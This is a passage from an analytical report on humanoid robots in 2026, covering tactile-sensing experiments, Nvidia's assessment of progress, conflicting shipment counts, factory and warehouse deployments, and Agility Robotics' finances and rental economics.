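| *FELT* | four tasks, real robot | 80 | 62.5% | 45% |
| Chen and colleagues | picking up a cube, real hand | 30 | 93% | 37% |
| Wang and colleagues | inserting a tube, simulation | 100 | 99% | 31% |

Touch helped in all four, and the differences in success rate are mostly too large to be luck. The size of the benefit depends on what the camera can see. In *TacVLA* (2026), a robot with touch succeeded at taking objects apart 83.75% of the time, against 63.75% for a camera-only model. When the task was to pick objects from a box that blocked the camera's view, the success rate was 70% with touch and 10% without it.

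In the tube test, the model without touch kept pushing down, pulling back and trying again in almost the same place. The model with touch tilted the tube and moved it sideways, compared how the gel deformed each time, and continued in the direction with less resistance.

Some of these comparisons may exaggerate the benefit of touch. A robot that has learned to use touch does badly when researchers remove it, as the woman with numb fingertips did, but a robot that never had touch learns to work without it. The fair comparison is therefore with a robot trained without touch. *FELT* tested both kinds, and the version trained on cameras alone averaged 45%, while the version trained with touch and then deprived of it averaged 36%.

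Installing sensors isn't enough either. When Li and colleagues gave the robot touch without their special training method, it succeeded 47.5% of the time, slightly less often than with cameras alone. They think this is because most touch readings are predictable. When a gripper closes on a can, the gel squashes, and the network could have worked that out from the picture and its own movements. They therefore train it to predict only the surprising part of the change, ν:

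*ν = ΔX − E[ΔX | X, o, a]*

Here Δ*X* is the change in the touch reading over about the next half second, *X* is the current reading, *o* is what the cameras see and *a* is how the robot moves. *E* is the expected change given *X*, *o* and *a*. The surprising part is largest just before contact and as an object begins to slip, when fingertips are useful to people too. Training on the surprising part raised success by 23 percentage points with the same gripper and sensor.

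That gain still leaves the robot far from human level. It wiped a board clean 88% of the time and unscrewed a bottle cap 82% of the time, but it fully inserted a plug into a power strip only 38% of the time, and 14% without touch. Most adults can do that almost without looking. The same method succeeded 95% of the time at a simulated insertion task, so the 99% that Wang and colleagues report may also drop on a real robot.

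Chen and colleagues' five-fingered hand also did better on easy tasks than on hard ones. It picked up a cube 28 times out of 30, but cleaned a table with a squeegee only 53% of the time. In simulation, with better information than a real robot would have, it succeeded 37% of the time at turning an object within its fingers, as people do when they shift a pen into position to write.

Robots may be able to use touch only in training, which would spare owners the cost of fragile sensors. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) tested this in simulation. Its camera-only robot averaged 77.5% on four tasks, but the average fell by 19 points when the camera conditions changed.

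### Talla's assessment in Seoul

On 9 November 2026, at a round table for reporters during Nvidia's AI Day in Seoul, Deepu Talla gave the company's most detailed assessment of each kind of robot's progress. Kwon reports that he compared the industry to the 100 metres at the 1988 Seoul Olympics. Talla said a sprinter who wants the gold medal first has to qualify by running the distance in about ten seconds. By that measure, self-driving cars and wheeled mobile robots had qualified for early commercial use.

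Huang counted some uses as ready for early commercial work even though they didn't yet work perfectly everywhere. His example was Tesla's driving software, which he said could now go three to five hours without the driver intervening, but still needed time to cope with more cities and satisfy regulators. He said factories and warehouses had installed about ten times as many mobile robots in the past year as in the year before. He also counted software that spots hazards on camera and arms that pick things up and put them down as ready.

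Talla put general-purpose humanoids in a different category because the robot's brain still needed considerable research before it could do extremely precise work with five fingers. In a keynote the same day, he made a similar point about polishing car doors, a task that doesn't need fingers. Nvidia and the Korean company Doosan are developing a robot to do it. *엔비디아 "韓, 피지컬 AI 핵심 역할"…SK·현대차·두산·LG와 AI 팩토리 협력* (Kwon, 2026) reports him as saying that such precise work is hard to automate.

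Talla's five conditions for using robots by the million were accuracy across many tasks, reliability over repeated attempts, safety, economics and people's acceptance. He thought most AI for the physical world had not fully met even the accuracy condition, according to a Chinese news report citing the Yonhap agency. The experiments on hands support his view. A robot that inserts a plug in only 38% of attempts is not accurate enough, and nobody has published enough repetitions of any delicate task to establish reliability. Hands that may wear out in a couple of months also make robots less economical.

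These conditions are for mass use, which is a stricter standard than Huang's. But matching a person also requires accuracy and reliability, so Talla's doubts about them count against the forecast.

Talla was also promoting Nvidia's software when he recommended testing robots in virtual copies of factories. Still, he came close to telling reporters that humanoids need years of research, though he gave no number of years. That message would help Nvidia less than saying humanoids are ready.

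In January, Huang named the hand, its motors and the missing sense of touch as the hardest problems, while Talla blamed the robot's brain. There is evidence for both views. Li and colleagues raised their robot's success rate from 47.5% to 70.5% by changing only how it learned, which supports Talla. But Physical Intelligence's gripper could not fit into a shirt sleeve, and as Huang's view would suggest, no software could have fixed that. Huang's complaint in TechSpot that a robot "only has eyes" was already out of date for the best hands, but fair for many of the robots on sale.

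The emphasis may also have shifted because the hardware improved. By November a company could buy a hand with 22 active joints for the price of a used car, and touch sensors had become a selling point. With better hands, weaknesses in the control software are easier to see. Seven weeks before the deadline, Nvidia's head of robotics was still calling for considerable research on the ability Huang expected to arrive last.

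## Counting the robots: shipments and who bought them

People are buying humanoids despite the robots' weak hands. Makers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint research cited in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Counterpoint's total for all of 2025 was about 16,000. Shipments count robots delivered to buyers, whatever their use, so these figures are relevant to Huang's forecast only to the extent that buyers wanted the robots for work.

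### Five counts of the same six months

For January to June 2026, the highest of three research firms' counts of humanoid robot shipments is about 30 percent above the lowest. *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (Counterpoint Research, 2026), published on 20 August, gives over 22,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports IDC's count of nearly 25,000. *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (TechNode, 2026) reports Smart Analytics Global's count of about 19,100.

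Chinese industry bodies give much higher figures. One alliance credits Chinese makers alone with over 30,000. ChinaTechNews (2026) lists that figure beside two of the research firms' totals. A committee's report, released at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, puts China's shipments at more than 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*).

The research firms' totals look fairly close until they are split by maker. AgiBot, from Shanghai, and Unitree are the two largest.

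| First half of 2026 | Total | AgiBot | Unitree | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,300 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | about 4,800 |

The last column is calculated by subtraction. IDC has the highest total but the lowest figure for Unitree, and it counts about twice as many robots from smaller makers as the other two do. So IDC probably counts more kinds of machine as humanoids, or tracks more companies.

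The 40,000 figure is hard to reconcile with these counts. By Counterpoint's figures, the five largest makers, all Chinese, together shipped about 19,000 robots, and the fifth shipped only 650. The rest of China's more than 140 humanoid makers would have had to ship about 21,000, or more than 150 each on average. That seems unlikely unless the committee counted machines that the research firms leave out.

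Much of the 432% growth that IDC reports for the first half of 2026 happened during 2025. The figure compares shipments with the first half of 2025, when makers shipped only about 4,700 robots by IDC's count. IDC's total for all of 2025 was about 18,500, so makers must have shipped nearly 14,000 in the second half. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were about 80% higher than that, which is still very fast growth.

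### What counts as a humanoid, and as a shipment

The total depends most on which sizes of robot are counted. AgiBot, the market leader, shipped about 5,200 humanoids in 2025, but only 1,300, or a quarter, were full-size, according to IDC figures in CGTN (2026). If the same proportion applied to every maker, counting only full-size robots would reduce this year's total from 38,000 to about 9,500. That is only a rough guide, since Unitree mostly sells its small G1, while UBTECH, a listed company from Shenzhen, specialises in larger robots.

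UBTECH used a size limit to rank itself first in the world for 2025 with sales of just 1,079 robots, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*. It counted only robots taller than 160 cm that were neither remote-controlled nor toys. These conditions are reasonable for an industrial buyer, but IDC's figure of 1,300 full-size AgiBots would put AgiBot ahead unless some of those robots don't meet the conditions.

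Including wheeled robots affects the total less. Counterpoint counts AgiBot's G2, which Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) describes as part of a wheeled range, and robots from the Chinese maker Galbot, whose newest industrial model has two arms and wheels. Excluding all Galbot robots would lower Counterpoint's first-half total by about 1,100, or 5%. Excluding the G2 would lower it further, but Counterpoint doesn't give a separate number for that model.

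For AgiBot, at least, counting robots produced or robots shipped gives nearly the same total, because the company isn't stockpiling unsold ones. It had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), and Counterpoint's figures for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 add up to a little over 19,000 delivered.

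Counterpoint Research seems to use "installations" and "shipments" interchangeably, so a robot it counts as installed may not be at work yet. *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* calls the 2025 total "installations", and the firm's August release calculates growth in shipments from what must be the same number.

Morgan Stanley's forecasts for China follow a stricter rule. They count only sales to outsiders, leaving out prototypes, trials before an order and robots that makers keep, according to Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in June that the bank expected about 28,000 Chinese sales in 2026. Counterpoint's worldwide total had passed that by September, and nearly all of those robots were Chinese. The bank's exclusions may explain some of the gap, but it probably also underestimated demand.

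Some discrepancies have no obvious explanation. The German think tank MERICS says China produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025, while Global Times relays a figure of 14,400 shipped by Chinese producers that year. The extra 1,600 could only have come from old stock, and output in 2024 was much smaller. Makers' own announcements don't settle such questions. Unitree says it shipped over 5,500 humanoids in 2025, which would put it ahead of AgiBot and reverse IDC's ranking. AgiBot cites Counterpoint when it publicises its first-half shipments, so it is hard to tell how independent the two are.

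Makers probably shipped around 20,000 to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, most of them smaller than an adult. Counterpoint is the most useful source for the rest of the year because it also covers the third quarter, in which it counted over 16,000 shipments.

### Who bought them

IDC estimates that around 70% of the humanoids shipped in the first half went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and state-run centres that record training data (Sellers, 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). The other 30% or so went into real-world work, up from about 16% in 2025.

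Because the market also grew, the number of robots in practical roles rose faster than their share of it. Thirty per cent of 25,000 is 7,500 robots in six months, compared with about 3,000 in the whole of 2025. Some of this increase could come from IDC reclassifying tour guides. In April, IDC (2026) listed guided tours among the uses "focused on demonstration, interaction, and technology validation", while Koetsier's summary of the newer data includes tourism among the practical roles.

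Counterpoint's breakdown is more detailed:

| Use, first half of 2026 | Share | Robots, out of 22,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, data production and research | over 60% | about 13,900 |
| Service and guidance | about 19% | about 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | about 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | about 1,100 |

The last three rows add up to about 8,100 robots, close to IDC's 7,500. So the two firms roughly agree on how many humanoids went to customers who wanted them to perform tasks, although their overall totals differ by almost 3,000.

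Smart Analytics Global disagrees with both. It says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* presents this as robots moving into the workplace, especially in manufacturing and logistics. But "commercial" can also include entertainment, and Counterpoint notes that AgiBot's small X2 is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for that purpose. If such rentals make up most of the category, the firms may agree on the facts, but if the 70% refers to factories and warehouses, it conflicts sharply with what the other two firms report.

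Helen Fang of the bank HSBC, who visited suppliers around the Beijing conference, gives a higher estimate for factories. She attributes about 50% of demand to factories, 30% to government and private programmes, and 20% to exhibitions and demonstrations, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Suppliers see orders before robots ship, so her split may describe future demand better than this year's shipments. A factory can also buy a humanoid to collect data or run a trial.

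Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in shipments in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a Chinese report of Counterpoint's findings. The shares by maker are consistent with this. UBTECH's share rose from 4.4% in the first half, or roughly 500 robots a quarter, to 19.8% in the third quarter, or about 3,200 robots. That rise accounts for more than half of the market's increase over its first-half pace, and Infox.ru credits it to a new line of lifelike robots for interacting with visitors. AgiBot shipped about 4,600 robots, slightly fewer than its quarterly average in the first half.

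A single customer, the amusement park operator Chimelong, may have nearly 1,000 AgiBot robots in its parks by the end of the year, almost as many as the roughly 1,100 humanoids that all the world's warehouses and logistics companies took in the first half.

### How many went to factories and warehouses

Counterpoint's shares make a rough estimate possible. Manufacturing and logistics took 18% of first-half shipments:

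*22,000 × (0.13 + 0.05) ≈ 4,000 robots*

Applying the same 18% to the nine-month total of 38,000 gives about 6,800. That is probably too high, because service robots drove third-quarter shipments, so the industrial share has likely fallen. If factories and warehouses kept buying at their first-half pace, they bought another 2,000 robots in the third quarter, for a total of about 6,000. A fair estimate for the nine months is therefore 6,000 to 7,000. Fang's 50% would give 19,000, nearly three times as many, so the estimate depends far more on which breakdown is used than on which total.

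Ethan Qi, an associate director at Counterpoint, says humanoids in industry, warehouses and logistics are still mostly in experimental projects, according to Infox.ru, and analysts expect a more noticeable expansion in the first half of 2027. If "mostly" applies to robots as well as to projects, fewer than about 3,500 of this year's humanoids are doing factory or warehouse work that their users rely on. The number could be higher if the few established sites have much larger fleets than the trials.

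Alex Zhou, the founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, gave a similar figure for 2025. Nexithon Technologies reports that he told Bloomberg in October that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide that year, that the number actually working was in the low thousands, and that buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment. His estimate fits IDC's data, which imply about 3,000 robots in real-world work. Zhou sells parts to the industry and gains nothing obvious by playing down its progress, though a hand maker might want customers to think that most humanoids still fall short.

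His "working" may not mean productive deployment, which is work that the user would otherwise have to get done some other way. It may include shop assistants and guides, which the factory estimate leaves out. Some of those do useful work. For example, Galbot's robots in pharmacies run with the Chinese delivery company Meituan have moved from a trial to regular operation. Adding such robots would raise the total for 2026, but probably not beyond several thousand. Most of the humanoids shipped this year went to people who wanted to study, train or watch them.

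### What the sales are evidence of

The shipments are strong evidence about manufacturing. At the third-quarter pace, manufacturers would produce 64,000 humanoids a year, nearly four times the annual output of around 17,000 implied by Epoch AI's April estimate, but only about an eighth of Epoch AI's production cap. According to Koetsier, the average price fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, although a shift towards smaller models could explain part of the drop. Humanoids also remain a tiny part of robotics. MERICS compares China's 12,800 humanoids in 2025 with 556,000 industrial robots, most of them fixed, single-purpose machines.

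AgiBot told the Global Times that its shipment figures prove its ability to make robots in large numbers "and crucially, to deploy them effectively". The figures support the first claim but not the second, because a robot counts as shipped even if it is never used.

The reasons people buy robots are better evidence of what the robots can do than the number sold. A performing robot needs balance and a rehearsed routine, and the best ones already have both. When a data centre buys a humanoid so that people can guide it through chores, the sale is evidence that robots can't yet do those chores reliably on their own. State support also makes sales harder to interpret. Fortune describes Chinese start-ups as having massive government backing, and public buyers may want to build up an industry rather than get a job done this year.

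Sales to factories are more informative, since a manager who buys a second batch has presumably seen the first one work. The growth in IDC's real-work category is therefore evidence for Huang's forecast. But a factory can find a robot useful at one task long before the robot can match an employee, and shipment data don't separate repeat orders from first trials.

### Forecasts and targets for 2026

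Analysts' forecasts of the year's total were mostly too low. In April, TrendForce predicted that China's humanoid output would grow by 94% in 2026, according to I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*. By Counterpoint's count, the world total had already grown by well over 100% by the end of September. Counterpoint's August forecast of more than 50,000 requires only about 12,000 shipments in the last quarter, fewer than in the third. Smart Analytics Global's forecast of 60,000 looks much harder to reach because, by its narrower count, makers would need to ship about 41,000 in the second half.

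UBTECH raised its 2026 target for the Walker S, its industrial line, from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. Counterpoint's market-share figures imply that UBTECH shipped about 4,100 humanoids of all kinds in the first nine months of the year, including its new visitor-facing models. It therefore needs an exceptional final quarter to deliver 5,000 Walker S robots.

The American makers Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids in 2025, according to research firm Omdia's figures in Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*. Agility's factory in Oregon is designed to build 10,000 robots a year, but Nexithon Technologies reports that the company has built about ten of its newest model, Digit 5. Agility's largest order, for 1,000 robots, comes from a related company, and deliveries start in 2027.

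Tesla didn't start building its Optimus humanoid on a production line in California until the last quarter of 2026. Sellers reports that Elon Musk told investors on 21 October to expect slow and "somewhat bumpy" growth in output. He said output of 20,000 a week was at least a year away. At that rate, Tesla would build more robots in a week than the whole industry shipped in the third quarter. Tesla expects to start selling Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027, so under Morgan Stanley's rule its robots wouldn't count until then.

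The forecasts have been less accurate about how the robots would be used than about how many there would be. In January, Counterpoint predicted that more than 100,000 humanoids would be installed in total by 2027, and makers passed half of that in September. It also predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of the robots installed in 2027. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and logistics took 18%.

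## Measuring output in factories and warehouses

The humanoid robots that companies have put to work do jobs whose output can be counted, such as moving bins and loading metal parts. These totals are the most direct evidence of whether robots match a human worker's output, which is one reading of Huang's forecast. But calculating hourly output per robot also requires the number of robots and the hours they ran, and companies rarely publish both.

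### Totes at GXO and Schaeffler

GXO Logistics, which runs warehouses for other companies, uses Agility's humanoid robot Digit at a site in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Digit moves totes (plastic bins) from small mobile robots to conveyors, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). GXO tried the robot in late 2023 and signed a multi-year contract in June 2024.

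Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at a GXO distribution center. This counts as productive deployment, since someone would otherwise have to lift those totes, and GXO, a listed company, vouches for the figure. But Pierce (2025) reported the same figure on 24 November 2025, in *Humanoid Robot Digit Moves 100,000 Totes at Distribution Center*, and GXO repeated it unchanged in October 2026. The total could be much larger by now, but a company that had reached 200,000 would probably want to publicize it.

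GXO also announced in October that it would bring Digit to two more American warehouses (Peachey, 2026, *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses*). The warehouses are in North Carolina and Tennessee, and the robots should arrive in early 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027*). GXO plans to start with the current model, Digit 4, and move to Digit 5 later. GXO's decision to add more of the same model after two years of use is stronger evidence than the tote count, because the company has presumably found the robot useful.

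Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and car parts, uses Digit robots to carry bins in its American plants. According to Sellers, Agility reported in its stock-market filing that the robots had moved about 25,000 bins with roughly 98% accuracy. Nexithon Technologies links the 98% figure to GXO instead of Schaeffler and includes Agility's qualification "while on-task". That wording suggests the figure excludes time the robot spent charging, waiting or broken down.

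At 98% accuracy, a robot that handles 60 totes an hour would still get about ten wrong in an eight-hour shift. If a colleague needed three minutes to sort out each one, that would take half an hour a day, which a site could tolerate. If one in ten of these errors stopped the conveyor, the site would have about one stoppage a day. Agility doesn't publish how often people step in, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

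### From a total to an hourly rate

The GXO total shows how far the published numbers can go. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) counts the totes from the June 2024 contract, and the milestone came about 17 months later. Assuming one eight-hour shift a day, five days a week, that is about 370 working days:

*100,000 totes ÷ 370 days ≈ 270 totes a day, or about 34 an hour*

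That rate covers the whole site. Agility's October presentation lists three robots at GXO, according to Nexithon Technologies. If all three had worked throughout, each would have averaged about 11 totes an hour.

The human rate is harder to find. Live in the Future, a website that compared the cost of moving a tote by different methods, estimates that a person makes 45 moves an hour, but this rate was not measured at Flowery Branch. At that rate, one person would move the site's daily average in six hours. So the robots together seem to have done about three quarters of one worker's job, or a quarter each if there were always three.

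This estimate could be far off in either direction. GXO may have started with one robot and added the others later, which would raise the output per robot. If the robots worked two shifts, their hourly rate would be half as high. They may also have spent much of the day waiting for totes, so the average would reflect how busy the warehouse was rather than how fast Digit can work. Live in the Future uses 60 moves an hour for a humanoid, apparently from a factory trial that Siemens called a "real-world milestone". At that speed, three robots working single shifts would have moved 100,000 totes in 14 weeks. Digit took 17 months, so it is either much slower than that or spent most of the time doing something else.

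Agility publishes running time only as a total for all its robots, which is more than 65,000 hours. Dividing the roughly 125,000 totes at GXO and Schaeffler by those hours gives fewer than two totes an hour. That would be implausibly slow for a working robot, so most of the hours must have gone on other work, tests or waiting. To complete the comparison, GXO would need to publish the robots' running hours at Flowery Branch, how often people helped them, and how fast its own staff do the same job.

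### Car parts in South Carolina

Figure AI's Figure 02 robots worked for 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Sellers reports that they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts and helped build more than 30,000 BMW X3s before Figure retired them. These totals are consistent with three parts per car.

Eleven months contain about 240 working days, so the robots loaded roughly 375 parts a day, enough for 125 cars. Calculating a rate per robot requires knowing how many worked at once and for how long each day. Even so, loading parts for a car line is a harder test than a demonstration because the line sets the pace and a late part delays other people's work.

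Michael Nikolaides, who heads BMW's production network, said Spartanburg had shown that a humanoid could operate "in an existing automotive manufacturing environment". He didn't claim that it had matched a worker, and BMW describes such robots as a supplement to its existing automation. After 11 months at Spartanburg, the company is still running trials, now in Leipzig with AEON, a humanoid from another maker, Hexagon Robotics.

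### A seat-belt line in China

The best published result for speed comes from a Chinese trial of a robot called the G2. The robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, and cut the time to handle a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. Nexithon Technologies names the maker as "PIABOT", presumably a mistake for AgiBot, which makes a wheeled humanoid called the G2.

This trial includes the running hours that GXO's total lacks:

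*2,283 tasks ÷ 8 hours ≈ 285 an hour, or one every 12.6 seconds*

That is so close to 12.9 seconds that both figures probably describe the same job. Nexithon Technologies doesn't specify whether the 18 seconds was a worker's time or the robot's own time before engineers tuned it. If it was a worker's time, the robot did about 1.4 times the worker's output and passes the worker's-output test at this task. Otherwise, there is no human rate to compare it with.

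The lack of errors is also good evidence. After 2,283 successes in a row, the true error rate is unlikely to be above about one in 760. But eight hours is too short to show how often the robot breaks down or whether it can handle a new batch of parts, and a maker can choose a good day for a trial.

Some other Chinese results are similar. CATL says its humanoids plug in connectors at human speed. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Aitu's sewing robots separate fabric pieces with 97% success and should pay for themselves in about 18 months, according to Nexithon Technologies. Separating cloth is delicate work, so 97% is a respectable success rate, but the payback period is an estimate.

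| Site | Task | Robots | Period | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GXO, Georgia | totes onto conveyors | 3 | from June 2024 | over 100,000 | about 98% (on-task) |
| Schaeffler, US plants | carrying totes | 3 or 8 | not given | about 25,000 | about 98% |
| BMW, South Carolina | loading metal parts | not given | 11 months | over 90,000 | not given |
| G2 trial, China | seat-belt component | not given | 8 hours | 2,283 | no errors |

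The figures for GXO, Schaeffler and the G2 come from Nexithon Technologies and Sellers, and those for BMW from Sellers. Neither source gives the number of interventions at any of the four sites. The number of robots at Schaeffler is uncertain because Schaeffler twice gave it as three, most recently in July 2026, while Agility's presentation lists eight.

### Agility's finances

What customers pay for a robot is more revealing than their public comments, which may just be polite. Agility is the first American humanoid maker whose accounts are public. It joined the Nasdaq stock exchange on 5 November 2026 by merging with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a listed shell company formed to buy a business. Churchill had filed the details with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in a Form S-4 on 4 September.

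Agility had net sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025 (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Its SPAC merger valued the company at $2.5 billion, about 1,400 times those sales.

In *Agility Robotics*, written for a venture capital firm, Sankar (2026) finds that even the $1.8 million in the filing overstates demand. About 87% of it came from selling robots outright, and nearly two thirds came from Agility's own investors, one of which bought five robots for $1.05 million. The line that includes income from rentals, trials, training and support came to only $213,349, down from the year before. That would rent one robot for about 25 months at the rate Agility plans to charge for its next model.

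Agility had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots, according to Nexithon Technologies, a little-known site. The figure is plausible given Sankar's breakdown. If it all came from rent and services, revenue from those was about 60% above its 2025 pace. The total is still small, equal to six months' rent on between three and four robots at $8,500 a month each.

Sellers, citing the filing, reports that employers pay about $500,000 to test Digit in their own operations. Agility's income for the half-year was therefore less than the fee for one trial. This may be because Agility records each fee in stages as the work proceeds, or because it offered discounts. The fee is close to the $535,000 that Agility expects to earn from renting out one robot for five years. Presumably much of the fee pays for engineers to adapt the robot and the site to each other, which a human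 recruit wouldn't need.

Agility has counted its sites in more than one way. Crowe reports that Agility had deployed Digit at nine customer sites. Nexithon Technologies describes nine facilities as "committed" and says GXO's warehouse is the only deployment a customer has confirmed. That last claim seems too strict, because Schaeffler has confirmed using three robots. Toyota's Canadian factories had contracted for seven robots and were installing three in April. The known robots at GXO, Schaeffler and Toyota total between 9 and 14.

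Agility probably has several dozen robots in the field, many of them in trials or bringing in little money. Its balance sheet at the end of 2025 valued its property and equipment, mainly robots at customers' sites, at $15.9 million. If there were only fourteen robots, each would have to be worth more than $1 million to account for that.

Orders are much larger than deliveries. Agility has more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5, all from one customer that wants to rent 1,000 robots for three years. GeekWire notes that, according to the company's own fine print, the sum depends on reaching certain milestones. Abdullahi (2026), in *Agility’s New Digit 5 Robot Has $300M in Orders*, also notes the caveats in the filings. As the robots go into service, the customer will receive warrants, which are rights to buy Agility's shares at a set price. In effect, Agility is returning part of the rent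 as shares.

Agility had built about ten Digit 5s by November. Selected customers are due to get the first in early 2027, and general sales should start by the end of that year, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). In the filing, Agility plans to have about 800 of them at work in 2027, 7,000 in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035. It hopes to have up to 25 sites by the end of 2027. Spread across 25 sites, 800 robots would average 32 per site, compared with three at GXO's flagship site.

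### Battery life, breakdowns and the cost of an hour

Agility plans to rent out Digit 5 for $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus about $25,000 for installation. According to Radar Digital, Agility's Jonathan Hurst told Ars Technica that the aim was to charge "an amount comparable to the cost of human labor". Whether the price is comparable depends on how many hours the robot works.

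Sankar puts the full cost of an American warehouse worker at $24 to $28 an hour, including taxes and benefits or an agency's fee. A robot that works one shift, five days a week, costs about $49 an hour. Its hourly cost falls to the worker's level if it works around 330 hours a month, or roughly two shifts.

That calculation assumes that the robot gets as much done in an hour as the worker. If it doesn't, the hours needed to break even rise quickly. With a monthly rent *R*, a worker's hourly cost *w* and the robot's output *r* as a share of a worker's, the break-even point is

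*hours per month = R ÷ (w × r)*

Taking $26 an hour for the worker and leaving out the installation fee gives these results:

| Robot's output per hour, compared with a worker's | Hours a month to break even | Hours a day, seven days a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 327 | 11 |
| 75% | 436 | 14 |
| 60% | 545 | 18 |
| 45% | 726 | 24 |

A robot with 45% of a person's hourly output would have to work almost every hour of the month to justify its cost. If it worked only a single shift, it would need to do nearly twice as much per hour as a person. A moderately slow robot can therefore save money in a warehouse that runs around the clock but lose money in one that runs a single shift.

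Battery life and charging time limit how many hours a robot can work. Sacra, an investment research firm, lists a four-hour running time among the features of enhanced versions of Digit, so the standard version presumably runs for less. A robot that ran for two and a half hours and charged for one would be available 71% of the time, so a site would need seven robots to keep five posts filled. *Agility dévoile Digit 5* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Digit 5 recharges in nine minutes. If it also ran for two and a half hours, it would be available 94% of the time. That would nearly solve the problem, since human workers take breaks too.

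Breakdowns are harder to plan for than charging, which can be scheduled for quiet periods. Suppose a robot fails after every 100 hours of work and waits eight hours for a repair. It loses only about 7% of its time, but if it feeds a conveyor, everyone further down the line may have to stop too. Sites can keep a spare robot or a person ready to take over, but either adds to the hourly cost.

The cost also depends on how long robots last. Agility assumes five years, which is almost 20,000 hours of work at the break-even rate of 330 hours a month. All the Digits ever built have logged a combined 65,000 hours, little more than three such lifetimes, so the assumption rests on very little experience. Agility also wrote $2.8 million off the value of its equipment in 2025. Agility didn't specify in the filing what lost value, but Sankar thinks earlier Digits went out of use before reaching five years.

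Under the rental plan, Agility owns the robot and bears the cost if it wears out early. The customer pays for idle hours, because the rent is the same for one shift or three. According to Nexithon Technologies, GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that the company has not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. That fits the arithmetic, and it means a customer in GXO's position is paying to learn how to use the robots before they save it money.

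The cost of an hour of robot work could fall a lot even if the robots don't become more capable. By Sankar's figures, building, installing and servicing one Digit 5 for five years should cost about $240,000 at first, or $4,000 a month. Agility hopes that mass production will cut the cost of the parts from $150,000 to $30,000, which would lower the monthly cost to $2,000. At a monthly rent of about $4,500, a robot as productive as a worker would break even on one shift. A buying boom in a few years could therefore result from cheaper robots as much as from better ones.

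A humanoid must also compete with simpler machines. Live in the Future estimates the yearly cost of a humanoid at $126,000, a worker at $53,600 and a purpose-built mobile robot at $22,800. If each works 2,000 hours a year at the site's estimated speeds, moving one tote costs about $1.05 with the humanoid, 60 cents with the worker and 15 cents with the purpose-built robot. Both robots could work longer hours than the person, which would lower their cost per tote. But a warehouse with enough totes to keep a humanoid busy around the clock may be better off with a machine that only moves totes.

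### Why factories have held back

Unitree's Wang Xingxing said this year that humanoids have spread slowly in factories because they are less efficient than workers and generalise poorly. These problems reinforce each other, since a slow robot has to work long hours to pay for itself, but few single tasks last 18 hours a day. When a worker runs out of totes to move, they can unload a lorry, but a robot that can only move totes has to wait for more. A robot that could switch tasks would fill its hours easily. Agility seems to understand this and intends Digit 5 to cover a warehouse's whole flow of goods, from unloading to shipping.

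Each deployment Sellers describes involves one task in one controlled area. *GXO Doubles Down On Humanoids* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that GXO has run more than 45 separate humanoid pilots. A company would hardly need so many if a robot could carry its skills from one warehouse to the next. The number fits Wang's explanation but doesn't prove it, because some of the pilots tested rival robots and a careful company would check safety at each site anyway.

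The seat-belt trial is the best counterexample to his first reason, because that robot may have been faster than a worker, but it doesn't contradict the second. Robots have always done well at single stations where identical parts arrive in the same position, and factories already use fixed arms for such work. A humanoid needs to be good at several jobs to justify its extra cost.

### Optimus, Atlas and Apollo in early December

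Much of the excitement about humanoids in industry concerns three robots that customers can't yet rely on for ordinary work.

Elon Musk expects the companies that buy Tesla's Optimus from late 2027 to use it first for industrial, dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock work, Sellers reports. Round-the-clock work is a sensible place to start because it spreads a robot's price over more hours. But in October Musk gave investors a schedule for making and selling robots, which can't be compared with counts of the totes and car parts that other humanoids have handled.

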